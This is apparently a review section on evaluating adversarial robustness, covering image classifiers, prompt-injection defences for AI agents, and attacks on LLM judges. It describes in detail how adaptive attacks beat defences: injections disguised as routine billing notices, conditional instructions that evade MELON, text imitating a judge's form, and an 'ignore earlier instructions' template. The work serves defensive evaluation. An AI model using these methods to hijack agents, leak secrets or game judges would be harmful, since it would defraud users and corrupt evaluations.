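Some of the broken defences had failed these checks in their designers' own results. The paper on error-correcting codes reported nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5, a limit that lets an attacker turn any image into a plain grey square. No classifier can recognise ten kinds of object from grey squares, so the attack must have been failing. The paper cited the graph of these results as evidence against gradient masking. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training kept 80% accuracy under a gradient attack, but only 67% on examples transferred from another model.

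Passing the checks doesn't prove much, however. Carlini and colleagues warn that a completely ineffective defence could satisfy every item on their list.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Hand-tuned attacks are slow to build and hard to compare. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combined four attacks into AutoAttack, which needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that shorten their steps when progress stalls. The third searches for the smallest change that alters the label, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses only the model's outputs. Each attack runs on the images the earlier ones failed to break.

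One of the PGD versions uses a new loss to avoid a common form of masking. Multiplying all of a classifier's raw scores by 1,000 doesn't change the labels it chooses, but can push the probability of the chosen label so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient of the usual loss to zero. The new loss divides the gap between the scores of the correct label and the highest-scoring wrong label by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so the factor of 1,000 cancels out.

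Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. The robust accuracy they measured was lower than the papers had reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models it was lower by more than ten percentage points.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, built a public leaderboard around AutoAttack, with the same datasets and perturbation limits for every model. They excluded classifiers that have zero gradients, make random choices or run an optimisation loop on each input, because standard attacks are unreliable on them. They also flagged suspicious results and invited adaptive attacks. For the top CIFAR-10 model in 2021, AutoAttack gave a robust accuracy of 66.58% and the best known attack gave 66.56%. A standard attack can therefore do about as well as the best known attack, at least on models that meet the leaderboard's conditions.

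AutoAttack optimises each image against the model under test, so it isn't a static attack, but its search methods are fixed and a defence can interfere with them. Tramèr and colleagues note that AutoAttack had been run on four of the 13 defences they studied, and only partly succeeded against two that they broke completely. It also can't be applied directly to detectors. They argue that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it.

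### Why adversarial training held up

Adversarial training means training a model to classify adversarial examples correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed it in 2014, and the version by Madry and colleagues chooses the weights θ that solve

min_θ E_{(x,y)} [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

The attacker tries to solve the inner maximisation, and the developer tries to solve the outer minimisation. In practice, the developer runs PGD against the current weights, adjusts the weights to classify the resulting images correctly, and then attacks the new weights. If the model learns to recognise a quirk in one round's attacks, the next round can search for examples without it. With a fixed set of attacks, a model can do well just by learning their quirks.

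Athalye and colleagues attacked a model trained by Madry and colleagues, and its accuracy under attack was still 47% with perturbations limited to ε = 0.031. They also tested a related method that trained on attacks made in advance against an earlier model, along with new single-step attacks. Its accuracy was only about 15% at ε = 0.015, a limit that is easier to defend against and at which the method of Madry and colleagues exceeded 70%. The two methods differ in several ways, so training on fixed attacks may not explain the whole gap.

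The attack used in adversarial training also has to be strong. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training appeared to reach 80% accuracy, but the training attack was weak. A better attack reduced accuracy to 30%, which was lower than adversarial training achieved without the encoding.

Even good adversarial training against small changes to every pixel gives a model only limited protection against changes measured in other ways. Robust models also make more mistakes on ordinary images than standard models do. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), the gap has shrunk in recent models but is still substantial, especially on harder datasets.

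### What doesn't carry over to text

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that robustness has become harder to define, achieve and evaluate with language models. One reason is that text has no equivalent of the 8/255 limit on pixel changes in images. Adding the word "not" can reverse an essay's argument, and an essay can keep its argument even when every sentence is rewritten. Tests of chatbots therefore usually allow any input.

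Gradient search also works much less well on text, because an attacker can't change a word slightly, as they can a pixel. Rando and colleagues describe such searches on text as close to random, and report that human experts were still finding stronger attacks than automated methods. A failed gradient attack on a language model is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than a failed PGD attack on an image classifier. Adversarial training is also less effective, because developers lack a strong automatic attack to run during training and so mostly train on attacks they already know.

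The correct answer is also hard to establish. An altered photograph keeps its original label, but to decide whether a chatbot's reply is harmful, researchers often use another language model. That model makes mistakes, and attackers may be able to fool it. If a defence filters replies with a similar model, it can score almost perfectly by blocking the replies that the grader would count as harmful, while letting through the harmful ones that the grader misses. When the target is an AI judge, researchers can easily see that an essay's mark went up, but a person may have to read both versions to tell whether it should have. Tests can also be difficult to repeat, because companies update their models without announcing it.

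Rando and colleagues acknowledge the objection that small pixel changes were always a toy problem and that researchers now deal with realistic attackers, but they point out that even the pixel problem is still unsolved after a decade. They accept that newer models are generally harder to attack, but think most of this progress is against average attacks rather than the worst case. For scientific work, they recommend narrower, formally defined problems on which researchers can measure progress.

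## What happened when language-model defences met adaptive attackers?

Designers of language-model defences mostly tested them on fixed attacks, as designers of image defences had done before 2018. Most of these defences failed when other researchers attacked them adaptively. Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve, most with reported attack success rates (ASRs) near zero, and achieved ASRs above 90% against most of them. Studies with weaker attackers have since found smaller gaps, and a few defences that restrict what an AI agent may do have held up so far.

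### Twelve defences and one loop

Two of the twelve defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, target jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. Nasr and colleagues tested the other ten against prompt injections. The defences belong to four families:

- **Prompting.** Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. RPO adds a protective prompt tuned on known jailbreaks.
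- **Training.** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign adjust the model's weights using examples of attacks.
- **Filtering.** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are detectors.
- **Secret knowledge.** Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the text under test, and treats a failure as a sign of an injection. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the agent takes the same action both times, the instruction probably came from the text and not from the user.

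The attacks all followed the same loop:

1. Propose one or more attack texts.
2. Score each one by running it against the defended system.
3. Select the most promising.
4. Update the way of proposing new texts, and repeat.

Nasr and colleagues built four versions of this loop. The gradient version is slow, since the standard method can take 500 steps of 512 queries each to write a 20-token suffix. They used the gradient version only against RPO.

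In the reinforcement-learning version, a language model had five tries at writing an attack and received the response and a score after each one. It repeated this in 32 separate sessions for each item, and training then made its more successful approaches more likely. The model had no safety training, and its input included the methods section of the paper that described the defence.

The search version kept a pool of earlier attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro read some of them, along with the agent's responses, and wrote eight new candidates. Another model rated each candidate's progress from 1 to 10, so that failed attempts could still guide the search. When the defence was a detector, the attacker also saw the detector's confidence score. In the human version, contestants wrote and revised the attacks themselves. Nasr and colleagues checked all the attacks by hand to make sure that none had just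 exploited a flaw in the scoring.

### Static and adaptive results

The table shows AgentDojo benchmark results for the seven defences that Nasr and colleagues combined with several models. Each pair of figures gives the ASR of AgentDojo's standard injection template, then the ASR of the search attack, which could use up to 800 queries per scenario. MetaSecAlign 70B is itself a defence, a version of Llama 3.3 trained to resist injections. The last column shows how often Gemini completed the user's task when there was no attack.

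| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | MetaSecAlign 70B | Tasks completed by Gemini, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 5% → 96% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% | 1% → 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% | 4% → 99% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% | 6% → 94% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% | 0% → 64% | 39% |
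| PromptGuard | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% | 4% → 95% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% | 4% → 82% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% | 0% → 84% | 58% |

Nasr and colleagues summarise the two prompting defences as having an attack success rate "as low as 1%" against static attacks and above 95% against adaptive ones. The 1% comes only from Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, a model the static template rarely fooled even without a defence. On Gemini, the template succeeded 28% of the time against Spotlighting and 30% of the time against no defence, so Spotlighting did almost nothing there even in the static test. The zeros for GPT-5 Mini aren't evidence for any of the defences either, because the template never worked on that model. There, the static test overestimated the robustness of the model itself.

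MetaSecAlign's designers reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's static attacks. Nasr and colleagues, using their own selection of scenarios, measured 5% with static attacks and 96% with the search attack.

PIGuard and MELON are the clearest examples of added defences that looked strong in the static test but not against the adaptive search. Each reduced the template's ASR on Gemini from 30% to zero, but the search then reached 71% against PIGuard and 89% against MELON. PIGuard resisted better than the other filters, but with it in place Gemini completed barely half as many of its users' tasks.

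Some defences slowed the attacker. Successful searches against Gemini needed a median of 13 queries with no defence and 46 with PIGuard, which could matter to an attacker who gets only one attempt. On GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting and PIGuard cut the adaptive ASR from 75% to just under 50%. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would break that model too, but they didn't test this. Researchers disagree about how large a budget a test should allow.

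The remaining defences did no better. Against RPO, the reinforcement-learning attack succeeded on 98% of harmful requests and the gradient attack on 96%. Circuit Breakers failed on every harmful request, and StruQ failed in every case tested. To beat Data Sentinel, the attacker had to evade detection and make the model do a different job, such as detecting spam when the user had asked whether a text was positive or negative. The attack evaded detection every time, and the model did the attacker's job with over 80% accuracy.

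Many of the successful texts didn't look like attacks. One that beat Prompt Sandwiching presented the malicious action as a step the agent had to finish before doing what the user wanted, so repeating the user's request didn't help. Texts that beat the trained models often imitated system messages, and texts that beat the detectors read like routine office notes. A conditional instruction beat MELON by telling the agent to do nothing unusual if its task was to summarise, so the second run showed no malicious action. The search succeeded in 76% of scenarios on Llama 3.3 without information about how MELON worked, and in 95% with it.

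Nasr and colleagues left out defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because most of their attacks would certainly have failed against those defences. Their results therefore apply to defences that rely on a model to recognise or resist bad text.

### People against the search

The human attackers took part in an online contest with over 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants submitted a text, watched the agent's reasoning and actions, and revised the text. Prizes went partly to the shortest working texts, so people kept going after their first success. Contestants beat every challenge and produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON.

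Most submissions failed, however. Against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro protected by MELON, 0.4% succeeded, compared with 11.1% without MELON. That looks like strong protection if each attacker gets one try, but if every try had an independent 0.4% chance, 500 tries would produce at least one success about 87% of the time.

Nasr and colleagues compared the contestants with the search attack on 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of the scenarios, and the contestants together succeeded in all of them. The comparison favours the contestants, because many people attempted each scenario independently but the search ran only once on each. Three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. So the contest shows that a crowd can beat a single automated run, but it's weak evidence that a typical skilled person can.

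### An attacker who sees only success

In AutoDojo, the attack by Ma and colleagues that counts an injection's successes across different users' requests, the attacker sees neither a detector's confidence score nor the agent's reasoning, and isn't told which defence is running. This addresses a possible objection that few real attackers see such scores or reasoning. A language model reads a leaderboard of earlier attempts, proposes reasons they failed and writes a new one, for only six rounds per target.

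Ma and colleagues ran AutoDojo against ten defences and five models, again in AgentDojo's environments. The table shows eight rows of their results for GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model.

| Defence | What it does | Static ASR | Adaptive ASR | Tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| PIGuard | Removes sentences that look like injections | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
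| Protect AI | Removes sentences that look like injections | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| DataFilter | Uses a language model to delete injected instructions | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| DRIFT | Plans the agent's steps and checks any departure | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| Progent | Allows only actions that fit a policy based on the user's request | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| ROPE | Blocks sensitive details that come from untrusted text | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |
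| CaMeL | Writes a program from the request alone and tracks where data came from | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |

(The adaptive figure is sometimes the lower one, partly because Ma and colleagues didn't let the attacker fall back on an old injection.)

The attack success rate against PIGuard rose from 0% to 28% on the model that was easiest to attack, the largest rise in the study. On the other four models, AutoDojo's success rate against PIGuard never exceeded 10.5%. On Claude Haiku 4.5 it was 0.8%, but it was only 1.8% on that model with no defence.

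The 28% is also far below the 71% that Nasr and colleagues measured against PIGuard on Gemini, but the models, scenarios and attackers differ. Nasr and colleagues used up to 800 queries to fit a text to one scenario, while AutoDojo's text had to work for several users with different requests. When Ma and colleagues let their attacker fit the text to each request, its ASR on travel tasks rose from 8.6% to 15.7%. The 28% and 71% are best read as PIGuard's failure rates against two different attackers.

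In one example, a user asked the agent to pay a bill. The static attack hid a message in the bill addressed to the AI assistant, and PIGuard removed it. AutoDojo rewrote the injection as an ordinary billing notice with a new account number. The notice contained nothing that read like a command, so PIGuard let it through and the agent paid the attacker.

Such disguises worked best when the user asked the agent to follow instructions in the text, for example to do everything on a to-do list. AutoDojo succeeded against PIGuard in 54% of these cases, compared with 17% of cases where the user spelled out what to do. The 54% is imprecise because it comes from only 24 cases.

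Progent resisted the attacks because its policy comes from the user's request, which the attacker can't edit. The agent can't send money if the policy doesn't allow payments, no matter how carefully someone words an injection. AutoDojo's attack success rate against Progent was at most 4.6% on every other model.

How much a defence reduces task completion depends on the tasks. On AgentDyn, a second benchmark with more open-ended requests, GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% of tasks without a defence and 6.7% with Progent. AutoDojo's ASR against Progent was 12.7%. With ROPE, the model completed 43.3% of tasks and the ASR was 2.9%. But several of the same researchers designed ROPE, and six rounds of search is a mild test, so an independent attack with more rounds would be more convincing.

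### Is the RETA comparison fair?

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* reports the averages given earlier, 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. The researchers ran the static attacks on 420 cases. To save money, they ran the adaptive attacks on only 40, chosen because simple templates had already fooled the undefended model on them. Some of the increase could therefore come from easier cases rather than better attacks.

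The averages above use the most successful attack against each defence. By the same measure, the ASR against the undefended model rose from 46.2% to 57.5%, an increase of about 11 percentage points even though there was no defence to adapt to.

On average across all the attacks, static attacks fooled the undefended model in 33.3% of the 420 cases. Nobody reported the figure for the chosen 40, but it can't exceed 100%, so choosing vulnerable cases can have at most tripled it. The table compares each defence's adaptive ASR with three times its static ASR, on the assumption that the choice tripled that too. All figures are for Qwen3-4B, a small model.

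| Defence | Static ASR, 420 cases | Three times the static ASR | Adaptive ASR, 40 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 100% | 32.1% |
| Spotlighting | 29.1% | 87% | 28.3% |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 31% | 27.9% |
| MetaSecAlign | 3.5% | 11% | 12.5% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 12% | 20.8% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 10% | 33.8% |

Even on this generous assumption, easier cases don't explain the results for PIGuard or MELON, but they could explain all or nearly all of the increase for the other defences in the table. On the study's second model, Llama 3.1 8B, static attacks fooled the undefended model in only 13.5% of cases, so choosing vulnerable cases could have had a larger effect. It could explain nearly all of PIGuard's increase on that model, from 2.5% to 18.8%.

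The assumption is rough, because the chosen cases might be ones where a particular defence is especially weak. Running the static attacks on the same 40 cases would have shown whether it holds. The study supports a real gap for two defences on one model, but its overall averages exaggerate the effect of adaptation.

The adaptive attacks in the study also look fairly weak. The best one succeeded against MetaSecAlign in 25% of cases, using up to 200 queries, while the search by Nasr and colleagues reached 96% with up to 800, though on a different model. Weak attacks could make RETA, the paper's proposed defence, look more robust than it is. RETA trains the agent to check that each action follows from the user's request, and no attack succeeded against it in more than 3 of the 40 cases. That's a good result, but so far only RETA's own designers have reported it.

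### Filtering the output in ordinary code

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets, including an access token, in the hidden instructions of a chatbot running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. A second copy of Gemini then tried to extract them, sending ten messages per round and building on the five that had worked best. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells tools for checking AI systems.

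They tested nine configurations. After 25 rounds, only the chatbot with no defence had given up everything. The five individual defences that relied on a model looked reasonably good at that point, but all of them had failed by round 277:

| Defence | Rounds until a critical leak |
|---|---|
| Screening the user's messages | 39 |
| Rules against revealing secrets | 49 |
| Markers around the user's messages | 84 |
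| Giving the developer's instructions priority | 247 |
| Repeating the security rules at the end | 277 |

The leak score typically stayed near zero for a long time and then jumped in a single round, so a tester who stopped after 200 rounds would have passed two defences that failed soon afterwards.

The remaining defence was ordinary code that blocked any reply containing text from the hidden instructions. Neither this filter alone nor a combination of all the defences leaked anything in three runs of 500 rounds each. Deep and colleagues conclude that developers should enforce security in application code, because no message can change how a text-matching rule works.

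The result of zero leaks is weaker evidence than it looks, because the filter and the leak score both search for exact text. If the chatbot had spelled a secret backwards, the filter would have let it through and the score would have recorded no leak. The same score guided the attacker, and it didn't reward such tricks. The experiment shows that the filter blocks verbatim copies, but it can't show whether the chatbot revealed secrets in other forms.

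Deep and colleagues also ran the combined defences without the filter. Of 5,000 attacks, 23 leaked something, but the worst leak scored 0.1, and a single complete secret would have scored 0.3. Even without the filter, then, several imperfect defences together kept the secrets from appearing verbatim, at least for 500 rounds.

### Government tests

The US AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had already found in January 2025 that newly designed agent-hijacking attacks did far better than the existing ones in the AgentDojo benchmark. NIST's *AgentDojo-Inspect* classes agent hijacking as a type of prompt injection. The institute extended AgentDojo during a joint exercise with its British counterpart, according to UK AISI's *AgentDojo*. It published the resulting evaluation as CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*.

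Testers also succeeded more often when they tried each attack several times. Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations* reports that the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had the same independent 57% chance of success, two attempts would have raised the rate to 82%. The smaller rise suggests that some malicious tasks were much harder to achieve than others.

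CAISI has since worked with the security company Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers on a large public competition to attack agents, which it describes in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. According to Gray Swan's *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised*, attacks that fool strong models transfer to other models, but simple tricks that fool weak models don't. A developer who tests a strong model with attacks collected on a weak one may therefore get a falsely reassuring result.

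The public data from the competition would have this problem. Gray Swan is releasing 95 attacks that worked on Qwen3-VL-235B, an open model, and considers them safe to publish because none worked on any of the closed models. A static test of the closed models with these attacks would therefore give an ASR of about zero. The two government institutes get the full set, and Gray Swan plans to hold new competitions every quarter so that the benchmark keeps up with new models.

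### From agents to judges

Detectors are evaluators because they classify text, so the results for PIGuard, Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor are direct evidence about evaluators. Each passed text as harmless even though it contained an injection that took over an agent.

The ASRs probably understate how easy it is to fool a detector, because an attack had to get past the detector and also control the agent. These aims can conflict, which isn't a problem for someone who only wants a "harmless" label. When Ma and colleagues told their attacker which injections PIGuard had blocked and how it had scored them, the ASR fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. They explain that the attacker began writing texts that got past PIGuard but no longer persuaded the agent.

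It's harder to draw conclusions about judges, because an attack on a judge aims to change a grade rather than trigger an action. An attacker stealing money through an agent must get it to pay a particular account, while a student attacking a judge needs only a slightly higher mark, which may take less persuasion. But agents look for tasks in emails and bills, and many successful attacks were disguised as such tasks. Judges have no reason to look for tasks in essays, so the same disguises may not work on them. Finding out which difference matters more requires testing attacks on judges themselves.

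The defences that held best against adaptive attackers would do little to protect a judge. Progent can forbid payments when the user hasn't asked for one, but a judge's only action is to return a mark, and high marks can't be forbidden because some essays deserve them. CaMeL and ROPE keep untrusted text from determining sensitive details such as an account number, but a judge's mark is supposed to depend on the essay, which is itself untrusted text. An output filter can check that the mark is between 0 and 10, but not whether the essay deserves it.

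## How much further do adaptive attacks move LLM judges?

Adaptive attacks usually move judges further than fixed ones. The gap was about 5 percentage points in one study and more than 60 in another, though in some tests a fixed attack moved the judge further. The gap depends largely on how strong the fixed attack was and on what information and resources the attacker had.

### The first attacks, in 2024

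Serious research on fooling LLM judges began in 2024, with models that are now old. In *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024) looked for a single phrase that would raise the score of any text it followed. Their search builds the phrase one word at a time. At each step, it tries every word in a vocabulary and keeps the one that most raises the judge's average score on some sample texts. The attacker needs the judge's scores but not its gradients, and this simple search worked better than a gradient-based one.

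They ran the search on a small model, FlanT5-xl, using 40 summaries, and then tried the resulting phrases on larger judges. Some phrases made Llama 2, Mistral and ChatGPT give the maximum score regardless of the text. Finding such a phrase takes an adaptive search, but anyone can then copy it and use it as a static attack.

JudgeDeceiver, by Shi and colleagues, targets judges that choose between answers. Al Masoud and colleagues class it as a prompt injection that makes the judge select the attacker's answer. The attacker optimises the injected text in advance and doesn't need a new search for every question.

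In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) attacked the public benchmarks that developers use to advertise their models. They submitted a "null model", which returns the same text whatever the question. In one of the benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 questions with those of a reference model. Persuasive texts that praised their own quality won less than 1% of the comparisons.

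Zheng and colleagues then wrote a text that imitates the layout of the judge's own form. This obscures where the answer ends, so the judge compares two invented, empty answers instead. The text had a win rate of 76.8% after the benchmark's usual adjustment for length. They then put a string of tokens in front of it and improved the string by random search, using public questions from outside the benchmark. Each step of the search makes a small change to the string, queries GPT-4, and keeps the change if GPT-4 becomes more likely to choose the null model. The win rate rose to 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified real model.

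Most of the improvement came before the automated search. The text that reached 76.8% did not change during the test, but its designers had fitted it to one judge's form, which makes it an adaptive attack. A tester who tried only the persuasive texts would have thought the judge almost immune.

### Why two similar studies found different gaps

Maloyan, Ashinov and Namiot (2025), in *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks*, compared fixed and optimised text on two small judges, each with 3 billion parameters. The judge reads a question x and two answers, a and b, and prefers a. The attacker adds a suffix δ to b and searches for

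max_δ [ P(B | x, a, b ⊕ δ) − P(A | x, a, b ⊕ δ) ]

where P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities that the judge picks each answer. The search starts from random tokens. At each step it uses gradients to find promising replacements, tries some of them and keeps the best.

| Text added to the losing answer | ASR, Qwen2.5-3B | ASR, Falcon3-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Random text of the same length | 1.2% | 1.5% |
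| Successful suffixes with their tokens shuffled | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| Fixed request to be chosen | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Suffix optimised mainly to make the judge's reasoning favourable | 15.2% | 16.7% |
| JudgeDeceiver | 22.8% | 24.1% |
| Suffix optimised for the verdict | 31.2% | 32.4% |

The first two rows are controls. They show that extra text alone rarely changes the verdict, and that the order of the tokens matters. The optimised suffix succeeded about six times as often as the fixed request. However, the researchers didn't swap the order of the two answers, so a judge's preference for one position could have affected the rates.

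Two of the same researchers found much smaller gaps elsewhere. In *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Maloyan and Namiot (2025) tested five judges with three fixed attacks and a genetic search. The search tries a population of 50 texts on the judge, then makes new texts from the best ones by combining their parts, replacing words with synonyms, paraphrasing, and inserting distractions. Twenty generations take 1,000 queries. The search scores each text on its success, weighted 0.8, and its similarity to the original, weighted 0.2, according to Maloyan's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*.

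An attack counted as successful if it moved the score by at least two points or changed the verdict in a comparison.

| Judge | Plain command | Rare words, then a command | Misleading context, then a command | Genetic search | Search minus best fixed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 57.5% | 48.7% | 67.7% | 72.3% | +4.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 66.7% | 55.5% | 67.4% | 73.8% | +6.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.1% | 47.5% | 47.8% | 58.2% | −1.9 |
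| GPT-4 | 32.4% | 28.6% | 41.2% | 45.7% | +4.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29.8% | 25.3% | 38.5% | 42.9% | +4.4 |

The search did better than the plain command on four of the five judges. On Llama 3.2 3B, the plain command did slightly better, by about four cases in 200. The 2025 paper's text says that the search won on every model, but its table shows this exception, and the thesis corrects the claim. Each rate has a margin of error of six or seven percentage points, so the data can't establish a small gain on any one judge, although four of the five differences favor the search.

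The two studies differ in their judges, tasks and definitions of success, but the strength of the fixed attacks probably explains much of the difference in their results. A fixed request worked 5% of the time in one study, and a plain command worked 30% to 67% of the time in the other, where the genetic search had less left to gain and no access to gradients. The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks can therefore be large because the tester chose a weak fixed attack, or small because the fixed attack was already good.

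The genetic search made more difference when filters screened the text. A filter that looks for typical injection phrases missed 32.1% of the plain commands and 63.7% of the texts from the search. Three filters together missed 18.5% of the commands and 42.1% of the search's texts. The thesis presents the search's figures as attack success rates, but the original paper defines them as the share of attacks that went undetected. Some of those undetected attacks would still have failed to move the judge.

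Committees of different models did better than filters. With seven judges voting, the genetic search succeeded 19.3% of the time and the plain command 12.4%. Maloyan suggests that an attack tuned to one model transfers only partly to the others, so the majority can outvote a fooled judge. But an attacker who can see the committee's verdict could run the same search against the whole committee, and neither study reports testing this.

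Tuning also didn't always help an attack transfer. Between open models, the plain command transferred 62.6% of the time and the text found by search 58.3%. From open models to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, the text found by search transferred more often, at 35.2% compared with 28.7% for the plain command.

### A fixed template that beat the optimisers

In the broadest of these tests, a fixed attack ranked first. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the RobustJudge framework, whose 2026 version covers 15 attacks, 8 defences and 13 models. Eight of the attacks are fixed and seven use a search. For each test item, such as a sentence to translate, the researchers had a model write a deliberately bad answer and checked by hand that it was bad. The attacker then tried to raise that answer's mark or make the judge prefer it to a good reference answer.

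Since an attack might improve the answer by accident, the framework subtracts any change in quality from the change in the mark:

iSDR = (1/N) Σ [ 0.1 × (s′ − s) − (q′ − q) ]

Here s and s′ are the judge's marks out of ten before and after the attack, q and q′ are the corresponding estimates of the answer's quality from 0 to 1, and N is the number of items. The estimates come from automatic measures, such as comparing a translation with a reference translation. If the mark rises from 3 to 6 while the estimated quality rises from 0.40 to 0.45, the attack scores 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25.

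In the main test, on translation, the most effective attack was a fixed template that combines several simple tricks. It ranked first on all four judges by all three measures. It succeeded 94.6% of the time when the judge scored answers and 51.1% when it chose between them. The attacks that searched using gradients or through a vocabulary had a negative average iSDR on all four judges, so on average they did worse than leaving the answer unchanged.

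This doesn't show that judges resist adaptive attackers, because the searches stopped after a fixed number of steps, and some ran on a different model, which makes them transfer attacks. The template suited both the task and the judging format. A sensible adaptive attacker would try the template first and search only if it failed, so they would do at least as well as the template alone. In tests of image classifiers, a gradient attack that does worse than random guessing is probably faulty, and a search that does worse than a template is suspect for the same reason.

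PAI-Judge, a commercial judge from Alibaba Cloud, seemed to show the opposite pattern. Li and colleagues tried five fixed templates and the output of one search on it, but its marks hardly changed. They then had a language model repeatedly revise a flawed answer in response to PAI-Judge's marks, but this didn't reliably raise the marks either. The attack worked when they added repetitive, irrelevant text to the end of the optimised answer.

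The scores then rose and fell erratically with length. PAI-Judge's overall score ranged from about 4 to 8. A second version, PAI-Judge Plus, gave the same flawed answer about 1 out of 10 at two of the lengths and about 8 at another. An attacker with one attempt would have to guess which length works, but an attacker who could retry would soon find one.

All of these results come from a single answer. Li and colleagues don't list the combined template, which did best in the main test, among their attacks on PAI-Judge, so it might have worked there too. They also report the long suffixes only on the optimised answer, so we can't tell whether length alone would have been enough.

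### What counts as a success

RobustJudge counts an attack on a mark as successful whenever its iSDR is above zero, so a rise from 3 to 4 counts as much as a rise from 3 to 10. An attack can also count as successful without raising the mark. If it adds irrelevant text, the mark stays at 3 and the estimated quality falls from 0.40 to 0.38, the iSDR is +0.02. The attacker gains nothing from an unchanged mark, although one could say that the judge should have noticed the decline in quality.

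The formula also assumes that 0.1 on the quality measure equals one mark. For text, Li and colleagues checked that the quality measure ranks answers much as people do, with a correlation of 0.87 on 200 outputs, but that doesn't show that its scale matches the scale of the marks.

The average shift in score (iSDR) gives a better idea of the harm than the success rate. Across seven attacks, GPT-5 had an average success rate of 82.8%, but its average iSDR was 0.118, or a little over one mark. The open model gpt-oss-120B had a success rate of 92.1% and an average iSDR of 0.256, more than twice GPT-5's. With one template, which told the model to ignore its earlier instructions, gpt-oss-120B's iSDR was 0.86, close to the full scale. Neither measure shows how many failing essays passed, which a school with a pass mark would want to know.

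An attack's success rate can depend heavily on how success is defined. Maloyan and Namiot's genetic search succeeded against Gemma 3 4B 73.8% of the time by their main measure, but it changed the verdict only 35.6% of the time.

### Is choosing between answers safer than giving marks?

Raina and colleagues found judges much easier to fool when they scored a single text than when they compared two. In comparisons, attack phrases improved the results only slightly, even against the model used to find them. One likely reason is that a phrase can raise the score of every text in the same way, but in a comparison it has to favour the text it is added to, whichever position that text is in.

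The results in RobustJudge seem to agree, with the combined template succeeding 94.6% of the time on marks and 51.1% in comparisons, though the two rates measure different things. An attack on marks succeeds if it raises the mark at all, while an attack on a comparison succeeds only if the judge fails to choose the reference answer. RobustJudge also compares a deliberately bad answer with a good one, so the attacker has to overcome a larger gap in quality than if the two answers were similarly good.

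The 51.1% is also hard to interpret because RobustJudge tries both answer orders and counts every failure to choose the reference answer, including any that would have happened without an attack. A judge that always picked the first answer would produce a "success rate" of 50%.

Li and colleagues also varied the number of candidates from two to ten, using one small judge, OpenChat-3.5. The attacked answer came first less often in larger groups, with the sharpest drop between two and three candidates. They conclude that extra candidates make it harder for an attacked answer to win. But a judge choosing at random would show a similar pattern, picking the attacked answer 50% of the time from two candidates, 33% from three and 10% from ten. To show that extra candidates protect the judge, a tester would need to compare the results with how often the same bad answer wins without an attack.

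The judge's instructions made a larger difference. One fixed attack, which presents the judging task as already complete, fooled Mistral 7B in 37.5% of comparisons under one published set of instructions and 96.3% under another. Li and colleagues then adjusted the instructions one component at a time to resist this attack, and its success rate fell to 14.2%. Under the new instructions, the judge has to write its own answer before reading the others. But the combined template, which they hadn't used for the adjustment, still succeeded 38.3% of the time. Defences fitted to a known attack often work less well against other attacks, and that seems to have happened here.

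### Defences that block honest answers

RobustJudge tested eight defences and shows how much ordinary usefulness a judge may lose when it is protected. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded about 59.7% of the time. "Usefulness kept" is the share of harmless answers a detector lets through or, for the other defences, how well they preserve the judge's normal marks.

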